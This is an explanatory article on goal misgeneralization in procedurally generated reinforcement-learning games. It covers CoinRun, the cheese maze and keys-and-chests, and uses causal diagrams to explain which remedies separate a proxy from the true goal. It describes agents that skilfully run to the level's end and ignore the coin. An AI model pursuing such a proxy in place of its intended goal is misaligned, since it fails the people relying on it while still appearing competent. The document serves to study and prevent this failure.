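# Causal diagrams of proxy goals in procedurally generated reinforcement-learning environments

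## Generated levels, proxy goals and causal diagrams

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained AI system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Many documented cases come from reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards and gradually adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. In several simple video games, agents learned to pursue something that merely accompanied the reward. For example, an agent trained on levels with a coin at the far end learned to head for the far end rather than the coin.

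The target is what the designer intends the agent to pursue and what the agent is rewarded for. A proxy is something that correlates with the target in training but can stop correlating with it later. In a computer game, these correlations can be traced to the program that builds the levels, the choice of training levels, and the rules that determine which events lead to reward. Causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects, are a way of writing down these sources of correlation.

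### From seed to level

Most of the games discussed below have no fixed list of levels. Instead, a level generator turns a random seed, which is an integer, into a level with its own layout and object positions. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the far left and must get past obstacles to a single coin at the far right. The same seed always produces the same level, and there are 2^32 seeds, or about 4.3 billion. For each level, the generator first draws a difficulty of 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, which influences the number, length and height of the level's sections and how often obstacles appear.

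The agent has no access to the seed or the code. At each step it receives a 64-by-64-pixel colour image and picks an action (later versions of the game offer 15). The game updates the scene and returns a reward, which is zero unless the character touches the coin. The episode ends when the character dies or touches the coin, or after 1,000 steps. A training algorithm then changes the agent's neural network to make actions that led to more reward more likely.

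Researchers generated levels to stop agents from memorizing them. They had long trained and tested game-playing agents on the same levels, where a high score could reflect a learned skill or a remembered sequence of moves. CoinRun lets experimenters distinguish the two by training agents on levels generated from some seeds and testing them on levels from others. A small network trained on 100 levels scored about 99 out of 100 on those levels and 67 on unseen ones. With 16,000 training levels, the scores were 89 and 88.

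*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to 16 games, the Procgen suite. Agents trained on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels needed as many as 10,000 to close the gap between their performance on familiar and unseen levels. In another experiment, agents played the levels in one fixed order. They became competent at the first several levels, but shuffling the order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. OpenAI's announcement of the suite, *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), reported that agents needed at least 500 to 1,000 training levels to generalize to new levels at all.

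These tests draw their unseen levels from the same generator as the training levels, so any regularity that holds for every seed also holds in the test. If the generator always puts the coin at the far right, an agent that runs right and an agent that seeks coins get the same score, no matter how many seeds are tested.

### Capable agents with the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) changed some Procgen games so that such regularities no longer held at test time. They say goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent earns low reward in a changed environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward.

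Their formal version compares two explanations of the path τ that the agent takes. On one explanation, the path comes from a goal-directed agent with some reward function R, and its probability is an average over the candidates:

A(τ) = Σ P(τ | R) · η(R),

where η(R) is the weight that each candidate has in advance. On the other explanation, the path comes from a "device", a fixed rule for reacting to observations, and D(τ) is the corresponding average over such rules. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if its test reward is low and A(τ) is greater than D(τ) on average. Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on a 20-by-20 grid, using artificial paths. A path that led straight to the place where the goal used to be counted as goal-directed with probability 0.9999. A path that wandered at random until it met a memorized route got 0.07. The calculation becomes intractable in large environments,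 so in the games themselves the researchers inferred the goal from behaviour.

The definition excludes plain incompetence. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) make the definition stricter by requiring that the system also be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. In one of their examples, an agent navigates a three-dimensional world full of obstacles. When they flipped its view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map. It failed to generalize, but one could not sensibly attribute a goal to it.

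The definition of goal misgeneralization also excludes badly written rewards, because it requires that the reward be correct and that the agent score poorly on it. If CoinRun's programmers had rewarded the agent for reaching the last wall, an agent that ignored the coin would have earned full reward, and the programmers would have been at fault.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues define goal-directedness formally but leave "low reward" undefined. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) measures how poorly a policy does on an individual level by comparing its reward with the most that any policy could earn there. If every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the target, training on that level can never discourage the proxy. A level is called distinguishing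 when some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short on the target, so an agent can earn less reward by pursuing the proxy. One example is a CoinRun level with its coin halfway along, on a ledge that a character running for the exit would miss.

### The four main cases

All four come from Langosco and colleagues, who adapted them from Procgen games.

- In CoinRun, the reward pays for touching the coin, which in training always lies at the right-hand end of the level. The candidate proxy is the end of the level, and the test levels have the coin in random places.
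- In the first maze game, a mouse must find a piece of cheese. The original game puts the cheese at a random spot, but the experimenters fixed it in the upper right corner for training, which makes the corner a candidate proxy.
- In the second maze game, the agent trains with a yellow diagonal line as its goal, at a random place in each maze. The test offers a red line and a yellow gem, so the agent has to choose between shape and colour.
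- In the keys-and-chests game, the reward pays only for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. Chests outnumber keys two to one in training, and keys outnumber chests two to one in the test. The candidate proxy is collecting keys.

Langosco and colleagues describe these games in prose and do not draw causal diagrams of them, so any such diagram is a reconstruction from the published rules.

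### Forks, chains and colliders

A causal diagram consists of variables and arrows. An arrow from X to Y means that X is a direct cause of Y, that is, changing X can change Y even when every other variable in the diagram is held fixed. Whether a cause is direct depends on the variables chosen, since adding an intermediate step to the diagram turns one arrow into two. *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* (Glymour, 2026) describes a causal graph as a picture of the data-generating process. This is the process that gave the variables their observed values, which for a generated level is a computer program.

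Most of what follows uses three small causal structures. *Methods in causal inference. Part 4* (2024) gives the rule for each, and the examples here apply those rules to game variables. "Conditioning" on a variable means looking only at cases where it has a particular value.

| Structure | Example | Are the outer variables associated? | After conditioning on the middle variable? |
|---|---|---|---|
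| Fork | number of sections ← difficulty → obstacle frequency | Yes | No |
| Chain | button presses → contact with coin → reward | Yes | No |
| Collider | saws → level kept ← enemies | No | Yes |

The fork follows from the published description of CoinRun's generator, in which difficulty influences both the number of sections in a level and the frequency of obstacles. This common cause makes the two features associated, though neither affects the other. The association disappears among levels of the same difficulty, provided that the generator has no other link between the features.

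In the chain, button presses affect reward only by bringing the character into contact with the coin. Once we know whether contact occurred, the button presses give no further information about the reward. The middle variable of a chain, here contact, is called a mediator.

Colliders are less intuitive. A generator might use two independent coin flips to give each level few or many saws and few or many enemies. A designer who finds some levels too easy discards those with few saws and few enemies, which leaves three equally likely combinations. All the levels with few saws now have many enemies, but only half of those with many saws do, so discarding levels has created a correlation that the generator did not produce. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* (2022) describes the same mechanism in medicine, where studies restricted to hospital patients can show a negative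 association between risk factors that are unrelated in the general population. Either risk factor can put someone in hospital, much as many saws or many enemies keep a level in the set.

This kind of selection can happen without a person looking through levels. In Heist, the Procgen game on which keys and chests is based, the player needs coloured keys to open coloured locks. Cobbe and colleagues report that the generator places both at random, subject to the level being solvable. This requirement alone makes the positions of a key and its lock dependent, because the key must not lie behind its own lock, so the lock's position rules out some positions for the key.

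### Observing and intervening

Diagrams of this kind are useful when someone wants to intervene, which means setting a variable directly, regardless of what would normally determine it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) represents an intervention by replacing the variable's own equation with a fixed value and leaving all other equations unchanged. In the diagram, this removes every arrow that points into the variable.

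A made-up version of the CoinRun fork shows the difference in numbers. Let half of all levels be hard and half easy. A hard level has many obstacles with probability 0.9 and, independently, many sections with probability 0.9; for an easy level both probabilities are 0.1. Someone who observes many obstacles can infer that the level is hard with probability 0.9, and so

P(many sections | many obstacles) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

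Now let a programmer add obstacles to every level by hand. The obstacles no longer carry information about difficulty, and the probability of many sections is what it was before anyone looked:

P(many sections | do(many obstacles)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

The notation "do" marks the intervention. Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, in *Causality: A Brief Introduction*, stress that the joint probabilities alone are not enough to calculate the second figure, since they do not show which mechanism the intervention replaces. A table of how often obstacles and sections occur together is compatible with either a fork or an arrow from one to the other. The source of a proxy's correlation therefore matters, because two proxies may track their targets equally well in training and still respond differently to the same change in the levels.

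### What the training levels can contain

The support of a training distribution is the set of levels with probability above zero. According to the documentation of *Procgen Benchmark*, the settings for the lowest seed and the number of levels determine this set for a given version of a game. Raising the number of levels enlarges the support, but only with levels that the generator's rules allow, and CoinRun's standard rules never place the coin in the middle of a level.

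If one level in a thousand has its coin in the middle, a designer can show the agent such levels more often or wait for it to meet one. If the generator has zero probability of producing such a level, reweighting the existing levels won't create one, and the training data can't show what happens when the coin isn't at the end of the level. The designer then has to intervene on the generator itself. This is feasible in Procgen because the source code is open and the code specific to each game is often under 300 lines.

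### A reward with known causes

In most fields that use causal diagrams, the arrows are assumptions. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* (2025) advises researchers to draw them from theory, earlier literature and fieldwork, and warns that different causal structures can produce identical statistical associations. Glymour gives the example of a 1986 comparison of kidney stone treatments, in which open surgery had the higher success rate for both small stones (93.1% against 86.7%) and large ones (73.0% against 68.8%), but the lower rate overall (78.0% against 82.6%). This happened because doctors tended to give the newer, less aggressive treatment to patients with smaller stones, which are easier to clear, but the success rates alone don't show how doctors chose.

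In CoinRun the corresponding fact is a line of arithmetic. In the version that Langosco and colleagues used, the rule is

reward = 10 if the character touches the coin, and 0 otherwise.

Contact with the coin is the only direct cause of reward. The reward rule does not include the end of the level, so moving the end wall while holding contact fixed would leave the reward unchanged. Any association between the end of the level and the reward must come from elsewhere in the program or from how the agent plays. Unlike an epidemiologist, a researcher can look for the source in the code and test a suspected arrow by changing a line and generating new levels.

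The game's code determines how pixels and rewards arise, but the training algorithm determines which features of those pixels the network comes to rely on. Langosco and colleagues note, for instance, that heading for a tall, left-facing wall would explain much of the same CoinRun behaviour as heading right. The agent also influences its own training data, since it learns only from the situations its actions lead to. A correct diagram of the game can therefore show which proxies were available and what would separate them from the target, but experiments are needed to find out which one the agent learned.

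The questions for each documented case are where the correlation between proxy and target came from and whether knowing its origin is enough to predict which remedy will work.

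## Three causal sources of a proxy and the remedies each predicts

A proxy can accompany its target because one variable sets both, because a filter removed the levels in which they differ, or because the proxy is a step on the way to the reward. An invented game, small enough to describe completely, illustrates how these sources differ. The predictions about it follow from its rules rather than from experiments.

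### One game, three programs

The game has a strip of ten columns. One column holds a coin, and one holds a flag that marks the end of the level. The ground continues past the flag, so the character can reach every column. In each level, the character walks to a column and jumps once, which ends the episode. The reward is 1 if it jumps in the coin's column and 0 otherwise. The flag has no effect. The target is touching the coin, and the candidate proxy is jumping at the end of the level.

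In the common-cause program, the generator draws a single column K at random and puts both objects there:

coin column ← K → end column.

In the selection program, the generator draws the two columns independently, and a filter keeps the level only if they match:

coin column → level kept ← end column.

There are 100 equally likely pairs of columns, and 10 of them match, so one level in ten survives the filter. The probability that a training level has both objects in column 4 is then

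common cause: P(K = 4) = 0.1

selection: P(both in column 4 | level kept) = 0.01 / 0.10 = 0.1.

The other nine matching pairs also have probability 0.1 under both programs, and every other pair has probability zero. The two programs therefore produce the same distribution of training data, and no number of levels would be enough to tell which program made them. The only evidence of the filter is outside the training data, because the selection program must generate roughly 10,000 levels to deliver 1,000.

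The reward path needs a slightly different game. A lever replaces the flag, and no coin is visible at the start. If the character jumps in the lever's column, it pulls the lever and a coin drops onto it:

lever pulled → coin released → contact with coin → reward.

The lever stands in a random column, and the coin lands in the same one. If an agent always pulls the lever, a record of lever and coin columns again contains ten matching pairs, each with probability 0.1. But here the proxy event, pulling the lever, causes the reward, and no coin falls unless the agent pulls it.

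### What each remedy changes

In the game with the flag, a coin-seeker always jumps at the coin and a flag-seeker always jumps at the flag. Both earn the full reward in every training level, so the reward does not distinguish them. A remedy has to make the flag-seeker earn less, or extract information from the existing levels that distinguishes the coin from the flag, and even then training may not find the coin-seeker. Without such a remedy, the behaviour that training produces depends entirely on the biases of the network and the training algorithm.

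Generating levels from more seeds does not help in the common-cause program. The distance between coin and flag is K − K = 0 for every K, so a million seeds give a million levels, none of them distinguishing. In the selection program, about 100,000 levels remain from a million seeds, all with matching columns. In the lever game, more seeds only add levels in which pulling the lever leads to reward. More seeds do help when distinguishing levels are merely rare. If one level in 1,000 were distinguishing, a set of 100 levels would miss them all about 90% of the time (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90), and a set of 10,000 would contain ten on average.

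*Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021) makes this argument about supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict a label from examples. Even infinite training data cannot supply the causal properties of the process that produced the examples, though knowledge about the specific task sometimes can. An experiment in *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) fits the prediction. The researchers trained an agent on 100,000 CoinRun levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, and then tested it on 50,000 changed levels. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, only 3.63% better than a script that switched at random between three rightward moves. The experiment did not compare training sets of different sizes, so it shows only that 100,000 levels were not enough. The diagram explains why ten times as many such levels would not be enough either.

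Randomized placement is an intervention on the coin's column. It removes the arrow from K to the coin and leaves the flag where it was. Suppose that the programmer does this in a share a of levels. The random column coincides with the flag's column one time in ten, so

share of distinguishing levels = a × 9/10 = 0.9a.

For a = 2%, this is 1.8%, or 18 levels in 1,000. The flag-seeker then earns 0.982 per level on average, compared with 1 for the coin-seeker. If every level gets a random coin column, the flag-seeker's average falls to 0.1.

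Whether a gap of 0.018 is enough depends on how close training gets to the best possible reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues model imperfect training as a search that may stop at any policy whose reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, is within a tolerance ε of the optimum. They prove that if the share of distinguishing levels is at most ε, the search can stop at a policy that pursues the proxy. With a = 2%, a tolerance of 0.02 would admit the flag-seeker, but a tolerance of 0.01 would not. The theorem doesn't determine which of the admissible policies a real network will learn. Choosing levels by regret is one way to make distinguishing levels more frequent.

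Langosco and colleagues found that goal generalization in CoinRun improved greatly when only 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins, and improved further with more randomization. The 1.8% figure doesn't apply exactly here, because a randomly placed coin may lie on the character's route to the end. Shah and colleagues instead varied the range of coin positions. An agent trained with coins spread uniformly over the rightmost 20% of the level later collected coins anywhere in the level. A causal diagram explains why such levels can separate the coin from the end, but not why the agent's behaviour extended to positions far to the left of any coin in training.

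In the selection program, randomizing the coin's column helps only after the filter has run. The column was already random, but the filter discarded the levels that distinguish the coin from the proxy, and it would discard any new ones created before it runs. If the programmer instead randomizes the column in levels that have already passed, the share of distinguishing levels is again 0.9a. In the lever game, the lever's column is already random and the coin follows the lever, so moving the lever doesn't separate the two.

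Dropping the filter restores the original 100 pairs, and 90% of the levels become distinguishing. The programmer could also let a few mismatches through. If one in 100 survives, the share among the kept levels is

0.9 × 0.01 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 8.3%,

which is much larger than 1% because mismatches are so common before filtering. Reweighting can then undo the rest of the selection. Inverse probability weighting counts each example in proportion to one divided by its chance of entering the data, so each surviving mismatch here counts 100 times as much as a match, and the weighted share returns to 90%. With the strict filter, the chance of survival is zero and the weight would be 1/0, so reweighting fails.

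*Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a use of this weighting in robot manipulation. In hindsight experience replay, an agent that misses its goal learns from the attempt as if the place it reached had been the goal. This gives too much weight to goals that the agent reached by accident, and the researchers corrected for it with inverse probability weights. The common-cause program and the lever game have no filter to drop or selection to correct.

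Statistical adjustment leaves the levels as they are. It compares only those that share the same value of the common cause, then averages the results over all its values. For the made-up fork of difficulty, obstacles and sections, this gives 0.5, the same answer as adding obstacles by hand. da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, give the version for an agent in state s that takes action x:

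P(R | s, do(x)) = Σ P(R | s, x, z) · P(z | s),

where R is the reward and the sum runs over the values z of the variables that need adjustment, such as a common cause.

The same calculation fails in the ten-column game. To find where the coin would be if someone put the flag in column 4, we need the probability of each coin column among levels with the flag in column 4, for each value of K from 1 to 10. The flag is in column 4 only when K = 4, so the probabilities for the other nine values are 0/0, and knowing K for every level doesn't help. Adjustment worked for difficulty because some hard levels had many obstacles and few sections. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) requires a related condition, called overlap, for one of its guarantees. Every value of the irrelevant feature that occurs with one label must also occur with another.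 The ten-column game violates overlap because a flag in column 4 occurs only with a coin in column 4.

The selection program has no common cause to adjust for. In the lever game, adjusting for the mediator might lead an analyst to wrongly conclude that the lever is irrelevant, because pulling it makes no further difference to the reward among levels in which the coin has been released.

The remaining remedy is to change what the proxy event leads to. In a share b of lever levels, the programmer can disconnect the lever and put a coin in plain view in another column. An agent that still pulls the lever uses up its jump and earns nothing, so all of these levels are distinguishing. A coin-seeking agent will jump at a visible coin and otherwise pull the lever. This remedy has no comparable effect in the game with the flag, because the coin is always in the flag's column. If the programmer deducted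 half a point for a jump at the flag, the coin-seeking agent would lose it too.

| Remedy | Common cause | Selection | Reward path |
|---|---|---|---|
| More seeds | Fails, since every seed gives matching columns | Fails while the filter is strict | Fails, since pulling the lever always pays |
| Randomized placement in a share a of levels | Works: 0.9a of levels are distinguishing | Works after the filter, fails before it | Fails, since the coin follows the lever |
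| Dropping or reweighting the filter | Does not apply | Dropping works; reweighting works only if some mismatches survive | Does not apply |
| Adjusting for the common cause | Works only if proxy and target sometimes differ | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Changing what the proxy event leads to | Fails, since both agents trigger the same event | Fails for the same reason | Works |

"Works" here means that the remedy gives training some information that favours the target over the proxy.

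### Confounding, selection and the reward path

Epidemiologists have established names for two of these sources. *A structural approach to selection bias* (2004) distinguishes confounding, which results from common causes of an exposure and an outcome, from selection bias, which results from conditioning on their common effects. In a drug study, the exposure might be taking the drug and the outcome recovery. In the game, the exposure is the end column and the outcome is the coin column. The filter conditions on their common effect, since the glossary in *Reducing bias through directed acyclic graphs* counts restricting a sample as conditioning. *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference* adds measurement bias, which has no counterpart in this game because the program stores every position exactly.

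Deng and colleagues apply the same division to reinforcement learning. They attribute spurious correlations to forks, which produce confounding bias, or to colliders, which produce selection bias, and they sort existing methods by the bias each addresses. They list adjustment for common causes among the methods for confounding, and inverse probability weighting among those for selection. They consider selection bias relatively underexplored in the field because researchers usually train and test agents in the same environment.

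Deng and colleagues argue that an agent is not immune to either problem, even though it chooses its own actions and each action is an intervention. The agent can learn what an action does without learning how the other features of a situation affect the outcome, and it may come to rely on a feature that was always paired with success in training. In the ten-column game, the agent can jump in any column and so learns what jumping there does. But it can't move the coin away from the flag, so its exploration never separates the two.

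The reward path fits neither category, because both concern associations that arise without one variable causing the other. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026), a study of language-model agents that store and reuse past experiences, restricts its search to pairs of variables that are associated but not connected by a directed path of arrows. It sorts these pairs by whether the association comes from a recorded common cause, an unrecorded common cause or a collider. In one example, an agent does household tasks in a simulation. A task that involves heating something brings up memories that mention a microwave, and it also makes "go to microwave" the correct action. The agent picks up the shortcut of going to the microwave whenever a memory mentions one, although the memory has no influence on which action is correct. This search would miss the lever, because a directed path leads from pulling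 it to the reward.

The association between lever and reward is thus genuine, and a designer who checked the game for confounding and selection would find nothing to correct. But the agent may learn to value the pull itself and not only the coin it releases. The closest parallel in the work on spurious correlations is the problem of predicting how helpful readers will find a product review. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which is more helpful, so the reviewer's sentiment affects helpfulness through the detail. Veitch and colleagues, who give this example, think that whether to call such a dependence spurious depends on the application.

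### Matching the training constraint to the cause

In supervised learning, designers often cannot generate new examples the way a game programmer can. They may instead add a training constraint that penalizes a model for relying on an irrelevant attribute, such as the background of a photograph. An unconditional constraint requires the model's output to have the same distribution for every value of the attribute. A conditional constraint requires this only among examples with the same label.

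Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove that no single constraint of this type is valid for every causal source. Any algorithm that always applies the same one will therefore fail on some datasets when the association between attribute and label changes. The reason lies in the rules for forks, chains and colliders. Call the features that determine the label its causal features. A good model should depend on these alone, so its output should satisfy whatever independence they satisfy. The two relevant diagrams are

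confounding: causal features → label ← common cause → attribute

selection: causal features → label → example kept ← attribute.

Under confounding, the label is a collider that blocks the path between the causal features and the attribute, so the two are independent and the unconditional constraint is correct. Comparing examples with the same label would open the path and make the features and attribute dependent. Under selection, the dataset contains only kept examples, which opens the path at "example kept". Comparing examples with the same label closes the path, so the conditional constraint is correct.

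Kaur and colleagues also cover cases in which the label causes the attribute. In a well-known dataset of bird photographs, for example, researchers chose a land or water background according to the type of bird. The conditional constraint is correct here too. With the lever, the causal arrow runs the other way, from the attribute to the reward. Kaur and colleagues leave out this reward path because they define a spurious attribute as one that does not cause the label.

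Veitch and colleagues had drawn the same distinction between confounding and selection a year earlier for problems in which the input causes the label, though for selection they also assume that the association is purely spurious. When the label causes the input, as when a reviewer's star rating shapes the text of the review, they derive the conditional constraint for both confounding and selection.

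Experiments support the theory, though they cover some sources better than others. Kaur and colleagues trained a model to recognize toys in photographs whose lighting depended on the type of toy. The correct constraint compared images with the same label from the same data source, and gave 85.4% accuracy on new data. Comparing images with the same label across sources gave 79.7%, comparing within sources without regard to label gave 76.2%, and the unconditional constraint gave 72.7%. They tested confounding and selection on synthetic data with only two input features. The selection dataset used a filter much like the one in the ten-column game. In one training set it kept only examples whose attribute and label summed to 4, and at test time it kept those whose attribute exceeded the label by 1. As predicted, the unconditional constraint did better under confounding and the conditional one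 did better under selection.

Veitch and colleagues tested language models on Amazon reviews. In one experiment, they marked the words "the" and "a" in a way that correlated with the rating, then swapped the marks. The swap changed 1.4% of predictions under the matching constraint, compared with 2.8% at best under the mismatched one. In another dataset, the mismatched constraint made the model more sensitive to irrelevant changes than no constraint at all.

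To use these results, a designer has to know the causal source. Kaur and colleagues show that data from several sources can reveal it under special conditions, but a person generally has to supply it. A programmer can get it from the level generator, but these constraints would still not fix the ten-column game. If the agent's choice of column must not depend on the flag's column, it cannot depend on the coin's column either, because the two are equal, so the agent earns 0.1 on average. If the constraint applies only among levels with the same coin column, the flag never varies within a group, so the flag-seeker satisfies it perfectly. In the toy photographs, by contrast, the association with lighting was 90% to 95% in training, which left some exceptions to learn from. In the lever game, the first, unconditional constraint would be harmful even if training included exceptions, because the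 agent has to respond to the lever's position to get the coin wherever the lever works.

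## Common causes in the level generator: CoinRun and the yellow line

CoinRun closely resembles the common-cause version of the ten-column game. Each level's length determines where both the coin and the end wall go, so an agent that heads for the end always finds the coin there. This rule is part of the original game, and the researchers who studied goal misgeneralization did not add it.

### How the generator places the coin

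The descriptions by Cobbe and colleagues and the documentation of *Procgen Benchmark* are detailed enough to reconstruct how the program builds a level:

1. It draws the level's difficulty, using random numbers that depend on the seed.
2. It chooses the number and size of the sections to suit that difficulty.
3. It puts the character at the far left and adds saws, pacing enemies and chasms along the way to the right.
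4. It puts the coin at the far right, next to a wall.

The program may carry out some of these steps in a different order, but this would not affect the diagram:

difficulty → number and length of sections → level length

coin position ← level length → end position

Difficulty influences the positions of both the coin and the end wall, but the two positions remain associated among levels of the same difficulty, because those levels can differ in length and each has its coin at the end. Among levels of the same length, neither position changes, so there is no variation to compare.

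Shah and colleagues modified the game so that they could set the coin's horizontal position as a percentage p of the level's length. The two positions then follow from

coin position = p × level length

end position = level length,

with p = 100% in the default game. The modified program drops the coin at the chosen point until it lands on something solid. Setting p to 50% moves the coin to the middle and leaves the wall where it was, so the coin's position is not a cause of the wall's position.

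Procgen's documented options change settings such as the number of levels, the difficulty mode and the artwork, but none moves the coin, so Shah and colleagues and Langosco and colleagues both had to edit the program to place it elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues changed only the test levels in their basic CoinRun experiment, but in the cheese maze they fixed the target's position in the training levels.

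Cobbe and colleagues used a different rule for placing coins in CoinRun-Platforms, a sister game to CoinRun. It scatters several coins at random across platforms and gives a reward of 1 for each coin, plus 9 for collecting them all. The agent sometimes has to retrace its steps, so running right is not enough. The game is much harder to learn. Agents trained on it for 2 billion steps, compared with 256 million for CoinRun, and training had still not fully converged. Cobbe and colleagues had designed CoinRun to be manageable for existing algorithms, and placing a single coin at the end of the level keeps the task simple.

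### A fork and a chain

A discussion on an internet forum produced a different causal account of CoinRun. The post that started it, *Models Don’t “Get Reward”*, argues that reward selects for certain behaviour rather than giving the agent something to want. Rewarding actions that led to the coin selects for agents that move towards the coin, but also for agents that always move right. One reply described the game as a chain:

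moving right → getting the coin → reward.

If the agent gets the coin whenever it moves right, nothing in training distinguishes this chain from a shorter one in which moving right leads directly to reward. The reply added that the shorter chain is a simpler description of the data, which might bias training towards it.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) similarly treats CoinRun as a case of causal confusion, in which a model learns to depend on spurious correlations in its training data. Earlier work studied causal confusion as a reason agents fail to learn any goal-directed behaviour. In CoinRun, the agent instead learns to pursue the wrong goal.

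The fork and the chain are compatible because they describe different variables. The fork concerns features of the level, whereas the chain concerns events during an episode. They can be combined into one diagram:

level length → end position

level length → coin position → contact with coin → reward

moving right → contact with coin

Whether the character touches the coin depends on where the character goes and where the coin is. The chain from the forum omits the coin's position, but moving right leads to the coin only because the generator places it on the right. In the lever game, by contrast, pulling the lever releases the coin wherever the lever is. Two interventions would distinguish CoinRun's rules from those of a game in which moving right always produced the coin, and from those of a game in which moving right gave the reward directly.

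| Change to the level | Actual rules | If moving right always produced the coin | If moving right paid directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin moved away from the route to the end | Running right earns nothing | Running right still pays | Running right still pays |
| Coin removed | No reward | No reward | Running right still pays |

Langosco and colleagues made the first change in their test levels, and agents that still ran to the end earned little reward. The second case needs no experiment, because agents are rewarded only for touching the coin. So randomized placement works in CoinRun, although it fails in the lever game.

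The forum reply is right that the default levels cannot distinguish the two chains. Its suggestion about simplicity is harder to assess, since an agent can learn to move right without representing any causal model. Langosco and colleagues suggest more generally that a proxy may be easier to learn if it depends on simpler features or gives more frequent feedback than the target. CoinRun's restricted view may also contribute. The image is centred on the character and usually shows only part of the level, so a coin-seeking agent has to head right before it can see the coin. For most of a training level, it would behave just like an agent whose only goal is to move right.

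### Moving the coin and hiding it

Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, which took about 30 hours on one GPU. The test levels placed the coin at a random accessible location. The agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles. This happened across several training runs with different random seeds.

The researchers then trained a series of agents with different shares of randomly placed coins. An agent failed in capability if it died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end of the level, and it misgeneralized its goal if it missed the coin and reached the end. The researchers measured capability failures on levels like those in training and goal misgeneralization on levels with randomly placed coins. Placing only 2% of the coins randomly during training greatly reduced goal misgeneralization,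 though one could not predict from the diagram alone that so small a share would be enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later measured comparable thresholds in maze games.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes touch it by accident. To estimate how often, Langosco and colleagues made the coin invisible and measured how frequently the agent still captured it. Touching the invisible coin still counted, but the coin could no longer influence the agent's movements through the image. If the agent was looking for coins, hiding them should make it miss more of them.

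The experiments differ slightly on whether the coin influenced the agent. Langosco and colleagues found that even agents trained only with coins at the end misgeneralized less often than the invisible-coin baseline, which suggests that seeing the coin had some effect. Shah and colleagues, who used a different training algorithm, found that their agent earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or not. In *CoinRun*, a paper mainly about a training method called ACE, the trained agent narrowly outperformed a random rightward script. This is weak evidence that the agent responded to the coin, because a trained agent may also survive more obstacles than the script. Together, the results suggest that the coin had at most a weak influence.

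The success rate alone is also a poor measure of the agent's goal, because the script reached 55.50% of the coins without being able to see them. The agent's behaviour in individual levels is more informative. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall while a coin was visible behind it. Shah and colleagues' recordings, *coinrun videos*, show an agent that dodges monsters and obstacles, reaches the end without the coin and stays there until time runs out, earning no reward.

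### The policy and the value estimate

The agents in these experiments have an actor and a critic, which share an image-processing network. The actor chooses actions. The critic uses the same image to estimate how much reward is still to come, and training adjusts the actor to choose actions that the critic's estimates favour. Langosco and colleagues tested them separately and found they had learned different proxies.

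For the critic, they compared its estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. High estimates near the end would not show a mistake by themselves, because the reward really is closer there in training levels. The algorithm multiplies a future reward by 0.999 for each step of delay, so a coin worth 10 has a value of

10 × 0.999^50 ≈ 9.5 at 50 steps away

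10 × 0.999^500 ≈ 6.1 at 500 steps away,

before allowing for the risk of dying on the way. What matters is whether the estimate at the end of the level falls when the coin is missing. It did not. The critic gave much higher values at the end than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage.

Langosco and colleagues also produced attribution maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the critic's estimate. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. The researchers caution that such maps are hard to interpret and that the coin might still have mattered somewhat. The image comparison is stronger evidence because it directly varies whether the coin is present.

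To test the actor, they made the end wall permeable. An agent whose goal was to be at the wall should stop there, or come back after passing through it. The agent kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. In a typical episode, the critic's value estimate was highest just to the left of the wall, where the coin lies in training, and fell as the actor continued right. The actor had learned to move right rather than to reach the place the critic valued most.

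Training did not require the actor and the critic to agree. In the default levels, the character can't go past the wall, and touching the coin ends the episode. Until then, moving right always brings the character closer to the place to which the critic assigns high value. The actor could therefore reach high-value states by always moving right, and its difference from the critic would show only in a level that continued beyond the wall.

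The fork of coin and end positions describes the critic's proxy well. But the actor's proxy is moving right, which is an action rather than a feature of the level, so it belongs among the causes of contact in the combined diagram. "The end of the level" is a reasonable name for what the agent pursues as long as a solid wall stops it there, but it does not describe both parts of the network.

The difference could matter when a designer chooses new training levels. Suppose half of the levels are mirrored, so the character starts at the far right and the coin is at the far left. An agent that always moves right will fail in them, but an agent that goes to the far end will still get every coin. Mirroring therefore produces distinguishing levels only for the "move right" proxy, while placing coins at random separates the coin from both proxies. Correcting only the critic might not be enough either,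 since Langosco and colleagues point out that the actor could misgeneralize even if the critic had learned the true values.

### Coins near the end

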